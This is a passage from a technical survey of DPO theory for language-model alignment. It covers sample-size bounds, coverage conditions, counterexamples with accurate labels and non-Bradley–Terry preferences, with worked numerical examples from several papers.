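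For log-linear policies, the gap in expected gold reward between the regularized optimum and the trained policy is at most r_max√(κ/2) times the parameter error, where r_max is the highest possible gold reward. The sample size then follows by solving for n. Leaving out constants, the gap stays below a fraction Δ of r_max if

$$n\;\ge\;\frac{\kappa d}{\Delta^2\gamma^2\beta^2}$$

The following table applies this formula to a small problem with 10 features, κ = 10, β = 1 and a tolerated gap of 10%.

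| Largest implicit reward difference (4βα₀) | γ | 1/γ² | Pairs required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 26 | 260,000 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 91 | 910,000 |
| 4 | 0.0177 | 3,200 | 32 million |
| 8 | 0.000335 | 8.9 million | 89 billion |

When the range is large, each additional unit multiplies the sample requirement by about e², or 7.4. The range cannot be smaller than the largest difference in gold reward, because the optimal policy's implicit rewards reproduce those differences. Lowering β doesn't shrink the range, since the optimal policy's log-ratios grow in proportion, and it raises the requirement through a separate factor of 1/β². An error of 0.1 in a reward difference changes the ratio of two response probabilities by 11% at β = 1, but by a factor of 2.7 at β = 0.1.

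These numbers make the problem look harder than it is. For a single pair, the number of labels grew in proportion to 1/γ, not 1/γ². The extra factor of 1/γ arises because the proof assumes that every label's random error could be as large as 1, although labels on a lopsided pair hardly vary. The number of labels still grows exponentially with the reward range, but with a smaller exponent than in the theorem.

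Ray Chowdhury and colleagues consider it reasonable for κ to be of order d, the number of features, in which case the amount of data required grows with the square of d. Unless the sampled pairs vary in every direction, the theorem also requires a positive λ, which adds a term that shrinks only with the fourth root of n. Halving that term takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for the main term.

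By the paper's own theorem, the parameter error of a log-linear policy goes to zero if the policy class contains the optimum and the pairs vary in every direction. This conflicts with the paper's warning that DPO may not converge to the optimal policy because the reference policy generated the pairs.

### The term that remains for neural policies

The parameter bound also covers policies whose scores come from a neural network, but with an additional error. Let α₁ be a limit on how fast a score changes as the parameters move, and α₂ a limit on how fast that rate itself changes. The second term of the bound becomes

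$$C'B\sqrt{\lambda+\frac{\alpha_2}{\gamma\beta}+\alpha_1\alpha_2B}$$

For log-linear policies, α₂ is zero. For neural networks it isn't, and the remaining term doesn't depend on n, so more data cannot reduce it. This term can be large even for a nearly linear network. With B, α₁ and β equal to 1, γ = 0.0177 and α₂ = 0.01, it is about 0.76 times C′, while parameter vectors in the class are at most 2 apart.

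Ray Chowdhury and colleagues state the reward theorem only for log-linear policies and remark that a similar argument extends it to neural ones. Any extension that starts from this parameter bound would keep the non-vanishing term, so it could not prove that neural policies converge, although they may still do so.

### A faster rate on the regularized objective

The rate also depends on how performance is measured. In *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) study log-linear policies with d_P features and find that DPO's gap on the regularized objective shrinks in proportion to d_P/(βn). Doubling the data halves this gap, whereas halving the bound on the gold-reward gap takes four times the data.

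The difference follows from the identity in the exact result. The regularized gap equals β times the KL divergence from the optimal policy, and close to the optimum that divergence is proportional to the square of the parameter error. Squaring the parameter error √(d/n)/β and multiplying by β gives d/(βn).

Their main comparison uses a stricter standard, the highest gold reward that any policy could achieve with no penalty for leaving the reference. By this standard, regularization adds an error of up to β times the KL divergence between the reward-maximizing policy and the reference. Raising β increases this error but reduces the estimation error. Nika and colleagues find that the best compromise is a β of order √(d_P/n), which makes the total error of the same order. With 100 features, 10,000 pairs and a divergence of 1, that means β = 0.1 and an error of about 0.1 from each source. With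 a million pairs, keeping β at 0.1 would reduce the estimation error to 0.001 but leave the regularization error at 0.1, while lowering β to 0.01 would bring both to 0.01.

For two-stage RLHF with a linear reward model of d_R features, the corresponding error is of order √(d_R/n). If both methods need the same number of features, d, DPO's estimation error is smaller once n exceeds about d/β², or 100 pairs per feature at β = 0.1. Below that, RLHF's error is smaller, and Nika and colleagues note that language models usually have fewer examples than parameters. RLHF also has an advantage if the reward is simpler than the policy. The optimal policy's log-probabilities are those of the reference plus r*/β, so the policy's features must express both the gold reward and the reference.

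DPO's apparent advantage with large datasets deserves some caution, because the RLHF rate contains no β and applies even at β = 0, so it cannot reflect the squaring of the reward error that regularization makes possible. If RLHF fits a reward with an error of size e and then solves the second stage exactly, its regularized gap is of order e²/β, which at a fixed β also shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

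Nika and colleagues claim another advantage for DPO when the gold reward is not a linear function of the features. In that case, RLHF keeps a constant error of up to twice the misfit, ε_app, no matter how much data it has. DPO's extra error is at most of order β times the KL divergence between the best log-linear policy and the true optimum, and they make it vanish by lowering β as n grows. This assumes that the divergence stays bounded, which it may not. Suppose the best log-linear policy settles on a response whose gold reward is 0.2 below that of the best response, and the reference policy gives both responses equal probability. At β = 0.01, the optimal policy gives the worse response a probability of about e⁻²⁰. The divergence is then about 20, and multiplying it by β gives 0.2, the full reward gap.

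### Policy classes without linear features

A bound in Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, which they take from earlier work, drops the linear features altogether. It applies to any finite class Π of policies that contains the optimum, with gold rewards between 0 and R_max. Up to a constant, DPO's regularized gap is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^{\max}\,R_{\max}^2\,e^{4R_{\max}}\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

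The logarithm of the number of policies replaces d, and C^max replaces κ. C^max is defined using the ratio of a policy's probability for a response to that response's probability under the policy that generated the data. This ratio is averaged over the policy's own responses, and C^max is the highest such average in the class. A policy that always gives a response found in only 1% of the data has an average of 100. Counterexamples with accurate labels show that some such requirement is unavoidable for DPO.

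The required data again grows exponentially with R_max. Raising R_max from 1 to 2 multiplies it by 55 through e^{4R_max} and by a further 4 through R_max². Viano and colleagues write that every known method that learns only from comparisons has such an exponential dependence. They cite a conjecture that no method can avoid this dependence with a fixed dataset, and a result that collecting new responses during training can confine it to less important terms.

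Their own remedy is to record how much better the winner is. One of their methods, ML-RDPO, adds to the DPO loss a squared error between the policy's implicit reward difference and a numerical rating gap. If the ratings are accurate apart from random noise of variance V, the factor R_max²e^{4R_max} becomes the smaller of R_max² + V and R_max²e^{R_max}. The exponential dependence on R_max therefore comes from having to infer the sizes of reward differences from rare minority labels.

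The bound for ML-RDPO, the second of those alternatives, also suggests that the larger exponents come more from the proofs than from the problem. As V grows, the weight on the ratings goes to zero and the ML-RDPO loss becomes the DPO loss, yet the ML-RDPO bound contains e^{R_max}, not e^{4R_max}. This agrees with the calculation for a single pair.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LatentCP-DPO*, separate several sources of error that other bounds combine or assume away. Their method first trains a pilot DPO policy on one set of labelled comparisons. With a second labelled set, it measures how often the pilot's predictions fail and constructs a range of plausible rewards for each new pair. It then trains the final policy on n_opt unlabelled pairs, against the least favourable reward in each range. The regularized gap is at most a coverage factor divided by β, multiplied by the sum of three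 errors:

- The approximation error is the smallest mean squared difference between the gold reward differences and the implicit ones of any policy in the class. It is zero if the class contains the optimum.
- The calibration error reflects the width of the reward ranges and the limited number of labels used to set them.
- The estimation error is of order d_Π/n_opt, where d_Π measures the complexity of the policy class.

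The estimation error has the same 1/n form as DPO's regularized gap in Nika and colleagues' analysis, but here n counts unlabelled pairs. Adding more of these pairs cannot correct errors from the labelled sets. Liu and colleagues prove that in some Bradley–Terry problems a bias from the reward ranges remains however large n_opt becomes, and in simulations with known rewards the gap levelled off above zero. At the settings of their language-model experiments, the calibration term is at least 0.56 on a scale capped at 1, even with unlimited data.

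The theorem doesn't cover plain DPO, which has no reward ranges and so avoids this particular bias. The approximation error still applies to plain DPO, and more data cannot reduce it.

### Reaching the minimizer

Except in the simulations, everything so far supposes that training finds the exact minimizer of the loss. For log-linear policies, Nika and colleagues prove that gradient descent gets there. The loss satisfies a condition under which the gradient can be small only when the loss is close to its minimum, so training cannot stall elsewhere. After t steps, the squared distance to the minimizer is at most of order

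$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(1-\frac{\beta}{n}\right)^t$$

where each step uses the whole dataset. The error falls by a constant factor per step, which mathematicians call linear convergence, but the factor can be very close to 1. With 10,000 pairs and β = 0.1, the bound takes about 69,000 passes through the data to halve. Liu and colleagues, by comparison, trained their language models for a single pass. Actual convergence may be much faster than the bound, but the theorem offers no assurance about a run of ordinary length.

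The algorithm in the theorem also differs from ordinary DPO in that it brings the parameters back within length B whenever a step takes them beyond it. This keeps the minimizer finite even when one response wins every comparison in the sample. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues likewise assume bounded parameters. Both restrictions exclude the policies on which the small-sample failures depend, so the finite-sample bounds don't contradict those failures.

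How fast gradient descent converges also depends on which pairs it trains on. Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, analyse policies with a separate score for every response, gold rewards between 0 and 1, and exact gradients computed from the true preference probabilities. For each pair, they measure the error between the gold reward difference and the implicit one. If training samples all pairs equally, this error is at most 0.588^T after T steps. An example with three responses shows that equal sampling cannot, in general, converge faster than linearly.

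With the right step size, a mixed sampler can cancel the leading part of the error on all pairs at once, leaving an error proportional to the square of the previous one. It combines equal sampling with pairs in which one response is drawn in proportion to the exponential of its reward and the other in proportion to the exponential of minus its reward. The combined weight on a pair with reward difference r is 2 + e^r + e^{−r}, the reciprocal of the logistic function's slope at r, so pairs on which the loss is flatter get correspondingly more weight. A practical version uses the policy's implicit rewards in place of the unknown gold rewards, and its error after T steps is at most 0.611^(2^T − 1). After five steps, the bound is 0.07 for equal sampling and 0.0000002 for the mixed sampler.

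That speed depends on an exact cancellation. With gold rewards between 0 and 1, the ideal weights vary only from 4 to 5.1, so modest gradient noise can hide the benefit. For noisy gradients, Shi and colleagues prove only that the mixed samplers quickly reach an error proportional to the noise, and they leave open whether equal sampling does the same. The practical sampler also needs labels on new responses as the policy changes, which a fixed dataset cannot supply.

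In their language-model experiment, a gold reward model labeled new responses over three rounds. On held-out prompts from a safety dataset, the mixed sampler won 80.7% of comparisons with the reference model, compared with 73.3% for ordinary DPO. Sampling both responses from the current policy, without the mixture, won 78.3%, so about two thirds of the improvement over ordinary DPO came from using fresh responses.

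Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, prove under similar assumptions that always training on the pair with the largest error takes less than half as many steps as choosing pairs uniformly. Finding that pair requires the gold reward, so in practice they rank pairs by a reward model's margin minus the policy's own margin. When they added 10,000 pairs chosen this way to the DPO training of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the model scored 35.4% on the Arena-Hard benchmark, compared with 35.0% for the same number of ordinary pairs. On AlpacaEval 2 the scores were 45.0% and 41.7%, but the difference nearly disappeared after a correction for response length.

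### Models with billions of parameters

The bounds are too loose to be useful when applied directly to a large language model. A model with 7 billion parameters stored in 16 bits each can represent at most 2 to the power 112 billion policies, so log|Π| can be as high as 78 billion. With 60,000 preference pairs, the square root of log|Π|/n is about 1,100, before accounting for coverage or the reward range. Even the reference policy is within R_max of the regularized optimum, so a bound this large excludes nothing. Training only 10 million parameters reduces the figure to about 43, which is still uninformative for ordinary reward scales.

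The log-linear theorems don't fit language models much better. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues suggest treating a language model's last layer as θ and everything before it as fixed features, which makes the model log-linear in its choice of each token (roughly, a word fragment). But the probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, and each of those has its own normalizing term. These terms depend on θ and on the preceding text, so they don't cancel when DPO compares two responses, and the policy over whole responses is not log-linear.

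The bounds give amounts of data that are enough in the worst case, but DPO can need far less in practice. In Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' film-review test, a GPT-2 model with hundreds of millions of parameters reached an average gold reward of 0.99 after 200 steps of 16 pairs each, or 3,200 pairs. The labels were always correct and the score left out the KL divergence, so the theorems do not cover this result. It still shows that counting parameters can greatly overstate the data needed for a high gold reward on an easy task.

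One possible explanation is that fine-tuning starts from a capable model and changes its behaviour in relatively few directions, so the effective number of features is small. None of these theorems gives that number for an actual language model, and κ and C^max are just as hard to determine because they depend on responses the data may not contain. The formulas are more useful for comparing ways of collecting data. Ratings or repeated labels help establish the size of a reward difference, and a reference policy with more varied responses reduces κ.

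## Counterexamples with accurate labels

The exact result requires more than accurate labels. Even with unlimited Bradley–Terry labels, DPO can miss the optimum if the data leave out some responses, or if no policy in the class can express the gold reward. If people's preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, no reward function explains them under that model, even if the dataset records them accurately.

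### Responses missing from the data

Song and colleagues construct a counterexample with one prompt and three responses. The reference policy produces the first two responses but never the third. It also generates the preference pairs, so the third response never appears in the data. The gold rewards are bounded, the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, and DPO's implicit rewards are accurate on the first two responses to within a small mean squared error. A policy can meet all these conditions and still have a regularized objective of minus infinity.

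For example, suppose the reference policy gives the first two responses a probability of 1/2 each, their gold rewards are 1 and 0, and β = 1. The optimal policy gives them probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269. Lowering both implicit rewards by 0.1 reduces these to 0.662 and 0.243, which leaves 0.095 for the third response. The reference policy never produces that response, so the KL divergence is infinite even though the mean squared error is only 0.01.

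The two implicit rewards still differ by exactly 1, so this policy also minimizes the DPO loss. Earlier counterexamples needed a response that always wins or a reward estimate with arbitrarily large errors, and this one needs neither.

Gopalan and colleagues object, with some reason, that DPO might never return such a policy. If each response has its own softmax score, the loss has no gradient on the third score, so training that starts from the reference policy never gives the third response any probability. The example therefore shows which policies the loss allows, and training may not reach all of them. A neural network shares parameters among responses, so training can change the third score anyway, as the drift in Fisch and colleagues' bag-of-words model shows.

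The matching positive theorem assumes global coverage, meaning that no policy can make any response more than C_glo times as likely as the reference policy does. This amounts to requiring that the reference policy give every response a probability of at least 1/C_glo. If m is the mean squared error of the implicit rewards on the reference policy's responses, then

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\text{constant}\times C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{m}$$

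The proof first bounds the gap by the average error in the reward difference between a response from the optimal policy and one from the trained policy. The data limit this error only for pairs of responses from the reference policy. Switching from those pairs to pairs from the optimal and trained policies can multiply the squared error by C_glo for each response, or C_glo² in total. Taking the square root leaves a factor of C_glo.

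### When every response has some probability

Language models compute token probabilities with a softmax, which never gives exactly zero, so C_glo is finite for a real model and the objective cannot be minus infinity. But C_glo can be enormous. If the reference policy gives each token of a 100-token response a probability of 10%, the whole response has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and C_glo is at least 10¹⁰⁰.

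The theorem's bound is then too large to be useful, and larger than the regularized gap can actually be. With gold rewards between −R and R, the gap is at most 2R + β log C_glo, which is about 25 for R = 1, β = 0.1 and C_glo = 10¹⁰⁰. That is still more than ten times the largest possible difference in gold reward.

Another construction by Song and colleagues shows that a much less extreme response can still make the policy far from optimal. All gold rewards are zero and β = 1, so the reference policy is already optimal. The reference policy produces one response once in 160,000 times. If the implicit reward is 20 too high on that response and correct on all others, the mean squared error is only 0.0025. Yet the resulting policy gives that response a probability of 99.97%, and its regularized objective is about −12. In a dataset of 60,000 pairs sampled from the reference policy, this response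 has a 47% chance of never appearing, in which case no label could reveal the error.

Choosing a different loss cannot remove the problem entirely. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound for every method that learns from a fixed set of n Bradley–Terry pairs sampled from the reference policy. In the paper's construction, the labels are clean and every response has positive probability. The optimal policy spreads its probability almost evenly over d responses, while the reference policy nearly always produces the same one, and each of the others is less likely by a factor of e^R. With d = 10 and R = 10, only about one pair in 1,200 compares two different responses. For the optimal policy that is hardest to learn, the expected divergence KL(π*‖π̂) between the optimal policy π* and the learned policy π̂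 is at least of order e^R/n or 1/d², whichever is smaller.

Collecting new labels during training can considerably reduce the amount of data DPO needs. Kim and colleagues analyse a version that repeatedly samples pairs from the current policy, gets them labelled and trains again. After a first batch of order e^R pairs, the policy produces more of the relevant responses, so each later batch is more informative. The total amount of data grows with log(1/error), whereas a fixed dataset must grow with 1/error². For an error of 0.01, these factors are 4.6 and 10,000. The first batch must still be large enough to make up for the reference policy's poor coverage.

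### Generalizing to unseen responses

DPO could hardly work on language models if it needed data on every response. When responses share features, it can do without data on some of them, as in a small example from Song and colleagues. Three responses have the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and the data compare only the first two. The printed example weights the features 10 and 1 in the reward, which makes the unseen third response the worst. The effect they describe requires swapping the weights, so that the gold rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10.

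The labels then show that moving half a unit of weight from the first feature to the second raises the reward by 4.5. The third response is another half unit in the same direction, so a log-linear policy correctly assigns it a reward a further 4.5 higher. With a uniform reference policy and β = 4.5, the optimal probabilities are 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. The second response wins about 99% of its comparisons, yet its probability falls from 0.333 to 0.245. A fall in the labelled winner's probability is therefore not always a sign of failure.

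Song and colleagues also tested this with 100 responses, 16 features and 10,000 labelled pairs, all drawn from a half of the responses that excluded the best one. Both DPO and an online reinforcement learning method made that best response more likely, while the average log-probability of the preferred responses fell. When they repeated the test with 500 responses and no shared features, DPO raised the average probability of unseen responses regardless of their quality.

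Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, state a theorem that seems to contradict both results. The theorem is that gradient descent never changes the probability of a high-reward response that is absent from the data. This cannot hold for models with shared features. Even with a separate softmax score for each response, an unseen response's score stays fixed but its probability can change, because the probability also depends on the other scores. From a uniform start, plain gradient descent would then keep that probability at or below its initial value, since every update raises one score by as much as it lowers another. The upward drift in Song and colleagues' second test therefore doesn't follow from the loss alone.

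### Regularizing on fresh samples

Two-stage RLHF works with weaker coverage than DPO because it computes the KL penalty on the policy's own responses. If the reward model's outputs lie between −R′ and R′, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 2R′/β. Song and colleagues therefore require coverage only for policies within that limit. Their bound for RLHF has the same form as the one for DPO, but replaces C_glo with a local coverage constant for these policies.

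The local constant can also be very large. A policy with a KL divergence of 1 may give 5% of its probability to a response that the reference policy produces about once in 25 billion samples. However, the policy that maximizes the RLHF objective cannot raise any response's probability by more than a factor of e^{2R′/β}. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 485 million, far below 10¹⁰⁰.

The comparison between RLHF and DPO depends on Song and colleagues bounding the reward model but not DPO's implicit reward. They acknowledge that RLHF could fail in the same way if its reward for the third response went to infinity. They argue that developers routinely clip or normalize rewards, while a policy's log-ratios have no natural limit. The finite-sample theorems for DPO do impose such a limit, which narrows the theoretical difference between the methods.

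Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO) adds the missing KL penalty to DPO. At each step, it computes the DPO loss on labelled pairs, then samples new responses from the current policy to estimate and penalize that policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. The new responses need no labels. Song and colleagues compared HyPO with DPO on Reddit TL;DR summaries, using two sizes of the Pythia language model and three random seeds.

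| Model | Method | Win rate (GPT-4 as judge) | Reward-model score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 0.16 | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 0.37 | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 2.43 | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 2.51 | 49.0 |

The drop in KL divergence is unsurprising, because HyPO penalizes it directly. The higher win rates are better evidence that the penalty helps, though HyPO still did worse than PPO.

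The general chat experiment started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that scored 26.0% on AlpacaEval 2 after correction for response length. DPO raised this to 28.4% and HyPO to 30.7%. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, DPO lowered the average score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO kept it at 8.09. HyPO also penalized response length in this experiment, so the KL penalty may not explain the whole difference. One pass through the data took 18 hours with HyPO and 3 hours with DPO.

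### Covering only the optimal policy

A less demanding condition is that the data represent the optimal policy well, whatever they leave out elsewhere. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure this with a coverage coefficient:

$$C^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

The constant C^max in DPO's finite-sample bound is the largest such coefficient in the policy class. Huang and colleagues want a bound that uses only the coefficient of the policy to which the learned policy is compared. Such a bound guarantees that the learned policy is not much worse than any policy that the data cover well, including the reference policy, whose coefficient is 1.

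"Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization" argues that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent poor coverage because it grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio. The chi-squared divergence equals C^π − 1, where C^π is the coverage coefficient, so penalizing it discourages poor coverage directly. The paper's method, χPO, combines both penalties. It replaces each log-ratio log z in the DPO loss with z + log z, where z = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x).

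The change greatly limits how much probability rare responses with overestimated rewards can gain. For example, a response might have a probability of one in a million under the reference policy, with β = 0.1 and all gold rewards equal. If its estimated reward is too high by 1, its probability rises to about 2% under the KL penalty alone, but only to about 9 in a million under the combined penalty.

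For a finite policy class, χPO's gap in gold reward is at most of order

$$e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

The bound still depends exponentially on the reward range, but it contains C^{π*} rather than the worst coefficient in the class. The regularization strength that gives this rate depends on C^{π*}. If C^{π*} is unknown, the bound contains (C^{π*})² instead.

A simpler remedy is to train on the sum of the DPO loss and a supervised loss on the reference policy's responses. Fisch and colleagues' pessimistic penalty does this. The existing guarantees for this approach assume a convex policy class, in which averaging the probabilities of two policies always gives another policy in the class. Neural networks don't meet this condition, and Huang and colleagues show that the guarantee can fail without it.

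χPO assumes that the reference policy generated the data. Many datasets violate this, including UltraFeedback, which contains responses from GPT-4 and several other models. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, propose a method called PEPO that needs no such assumption. It splits the dataset into L parts and trains a separate DPO-style policy on each, with a slightly altered loss that makes the estimated reward differences more cautious. After correcting for differences in scale between the policies, PEPO gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest value that any of them assigns to it. A response therefore becomes likely only if all the policies support it.

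With N pairs, |X| prompts and |A| responses, PEPO's regularized gap is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^{*}e^{R_{\max}}\,|X|\,|A|^2}{N}}$$

up to logarithmic factors. C* is the coverage coefficient of the optimal policy under the distribution that actually generated the data. The theorem covers only policies with a separate probability for every response, and the factor |A|² makes it useless as a numerical bound for language models. Even 1,000 prompts with 1,000 possible responses each would give |X||A|² = 1 billion. Barla and colleagues leave open whether a similar result holds for general policy classes.

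In experiments on UltraFeedback, DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few epochs and then fell, while PEPO's levelled off. At each method's best epoch, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model won 76.1% of comparisons when trained with PEPO, 70.7% with χPO and 69.7% with DPO plus the supervised loss. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. Two or three policies were enough for PEPO's win rate to level off, whereas the theorem requires 19 even with one prompt, three responses and a 5% chance of failure. The experiments therefore support requiring agreement more than they confirm the theorem.

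### A policy class that cannot express the reward

Better coverage doesn't help if the policy class excludes the optimum. Gopalan and colleagues show that with unlimited Bradley–Terry labels, DPO minimizes

$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} n_{ij}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*_{ij}\,\|\,p_{ij}\big)$$

where n_ij is the number of times that the data compare responses i and j, and p*_ij and p_ij are the true and predicted preference probabilities. The counts matter here because no policy in the class matches every pair.

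Their example has three responses, A, B and C, which are equally likely under the reference policy. The gold rewards are 2, 1 and 0 up to a constant, as in the earlier example, but here the policy has a single parameter, θ, and gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to e^{−θ}, e^{θ} and 1. Making B more likely than C therefore makes A less likely than C.

If nearly all the data compare B with C, DPO increases θ to fit the labels, which correctly mark B as better. The policy then ranks B above A, although A has the higher gold reward, and the policy's expected reward is lower than before training. The following values are for β = 1.

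| Pairs in the data | Probability of A | Gold reward | Regularized objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, before training | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B with C only | 0.09 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| 90% B with C, the others 5% each | 0.16 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| All three pairs equally often | 0.48 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| A with B only | 0.51 | 1.20 | 1.12 |
| A with C only | 0.87 | 1.75 | 1.09 |
| Best policy in the class | 0.66 | 1.42 | 1.15 |

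When the other two pairs are equally common, DPO moves in the wrong direction once comparisons of B with C make up more than about 65% of the data. RLHF with an accurate reward model would find the policy in the last row. It cannot do worse than the reference policy on the regularized objective, because the reference policy is in the policy class.

Each response has a reference probability of 1/3, so global coverage holds, and Gopalan and colleagues conclude that it is not sufficient for DPO. This doesn't refute Song and colleagues' theorem, because the theorem assumes that the implicit rewards are accurate, and no policy in this class has accurate implicit rewards.

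The failure also depends on the unbalanced data. Sampling both responses independently from the uniform reference policy would produce the three pairs equally often, and DPO would then improve on the reference. In general, the logistic loss is close to a squared error when reward differences are small. If the pairs also come from the reference policy and β is large, minimizing that squared error gives nearly the same policy as RLHF. In this example, RLHF's solution for large β has βθ = −0.50, and DPO's has βθ = −0.43. The risk of failure is greater when developers choose pairs by other criteria or take them from other models.

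AuxDPO, the fix that Gopalan and colleagues propose, adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each response in the data. It allows only adjustments that, for large β, would leave RLHF's optimal policy unchanged. In the example, these adjustments can raise A and B together relative to C. Adding 1.5 to both leaves the policy to account for differences from C of +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, which it can do exactly with βθ = −0.5. At β = 1, this is the policy in the row for A with B, and AuxDPO reaches it whenever the data include all three pairs, in any proportions.

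On a real dataset of n pairs, AuxDPO has 2n auxiliary numbers and enforces the restriction through a penalty. Language models have far more parameters than datasets have responses, so the responses' gradients may be linearly independent. If they are, only zero adjustments satisfy the restriction exactly, and the method reduces to DPO. Any benefit in that case comes from enforcing the restriction loosely.

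AuxDPO scored substantially higher than DPO in tests with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Before training with either method, the model answered 25.4% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning. Training on UltraFeedback raised the score to 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. Training on part of MMLU-Pro itself raised it to 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. These experiments don't establish that DPO scored lower because the policy class was too small.

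### Preferences that no reward explains

A larger policy class cannot help if people's preferences don't come from a single reward through the Bradley–Terry model. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure this kind of failure. Let f*(y₁, y₂) be the log-odds that people prefer y₁ to y₂. DPO approximates it by a difference between two scores, s(y₁) − s(y₂), and around any three responses such differences cancel:

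$$[s(y_1)-s(y_2)]+[s(y_2)-s(y_3)]+[s(y_3)-s(y_1)]=0$$

True log-odds need not cancel. Wills and colleagues sum f* around three responses in the same way, square the sum, and average the squares over prompts and random triples of responses. This average, the triangle-curl I, is zero exactly when the preferences fit a Bradley–Terry model, because if all the sums are zero, any response can serve as a baseline, with each response's log-odds against it as its score.

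Preferences can have a positive triangle-curl without being circular. Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 90% of the time. These preferences consistently rank A first, B second and C third. But the log-odds are 0.41 for A over B, 2.20 for B over C and −0.41 for C over A, which sum to 2.20. If the three responses are equally common, only two ninths of random triples contain all three, so I is about 1.07.

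A gold reward can also produce a positive triangle-curl if label probabilities depend on it through a function other than the logistic. If the gold rewards are 2, 1 and 0 and the function is the standard normal distribution function, the log-odds around the three responses sum to −0.42. The labels favour the better response in every pair on average, but DPO cannot reproduce their probabilities exactly.

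Wills and colleagues use the triangle-curl to bound DPO's excess loss, which is its expected loss minus that of an ideal predictor that can assign any probability to any pair. For a model class that contains the best-fitting scores, the smallest excess loss is at most I/24. If all true and predicted preference probabilities lie between q and 1 − q, it is also at least q²I/6, and adding capacity to the model cannot bring it below that bound.

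The closest score difference leaves a mean squared error of I/3 in the log-odds. The curvature of the logistic loss is at most 1/4, so the excess loss is at most one eighth of the squared error, or I/24. For the preferences above, the best achievable excess loss is about 0.032, which lies between the lower bound of 0.0018 (with q = 0.1) and the upper bound of 0.045. The upper bound is 1/(4q²) times the lower bound, so the lower bound becomes very weak when some preferences are nearly unanimous. The theory does not cover labels that are always correct, because their log-odds are infinite.

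With finite data, the bound on the excess loss has separate terms for the triangle-curl, the number of labels and the size of the network. The network term shrinks very slowly when inputs have many dimensions. With 1,000 dimensions and the smoothest scores the theorem covers, halving this term would require multiplying the product of depth and width by 2²⁵⁰. The theorem is more useful for separating the sources of error than for choosing a network.

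These bounds limit how well DPO predicts preferences, and they imply a bound on how often it shifts the probability ratio of two responses toward the preferred one. Wills and colleagues caution that doing well on either measure doesn't guarantee better generated text, since DPO can still lower the probability of both responses in a pair.

When preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, the choice of pairs affects what DPO learns, even if the policy has a separate score for every response. If both responses in a pair are drawn independently from the same distribution, each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one at the minimum of the DPO loss. The implicit rewards therefore rank responses by how often each beats a random response from that distribution. In the example, B ranks above A when all three responses are equally common, because B's frequent wins over C outweigh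 its losses to A. A ranks first only if C makes up less than a quarter of the sampled responses.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove a stronger version of this for IPO in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*. For some consistent rankings, changing the sampling distribution can move the best response to any position except the last. Under the Bradley–Terry model, DPO's optimum doesn't depend on the sampling distribution, as long as every response has a chance of being sampled. IPO's optimum still does, but only the gaps between the implicit rewards change, not their order. IPO keeps the order whenever preferences are strongly transitive, and by the win-rate rule, so does DPO. Strong transitivity roughly means that a preference never weakens as two responses move further apart in the ranking.

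Chen and colleagues looked for both patterns in HelpSteer, an Nvidia dataset of responses scored on several qualities. For each pair in a set of four responses, they chose a quality at random and turned the difference in scores into a preference probability. After filtering, they had 4,924 strongly transitive sets and 118 with cycles. Cycles were rare even though comparing different pairs on different qualities makes them more likely.

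Pan and colleagues describe the effect of the data in terms of winners and losers. If winning responses come from a distribution π_w, losing ones from π_l, and the two are independent, then DPO's optimal policy is proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y|x)}{\pi_l(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

When β = 1 and the losers come from the reference policy, the result is π_w, so DPO learns to imitate the winners. Independence between winners and losers implies the Bradley–Terry model, with log(π_w/π_l) as the reward, although Pan and colleagues say that the formula doesn't require that model. The implied reward reflects how the developers assembled the dataset, and it can differ from the gold reward even if every recorded winner is the better response. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, better winning responses consistently improved DPO's results, while changing the quality of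 the losing responses made little difference.

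## Theory of randomly flipped labels

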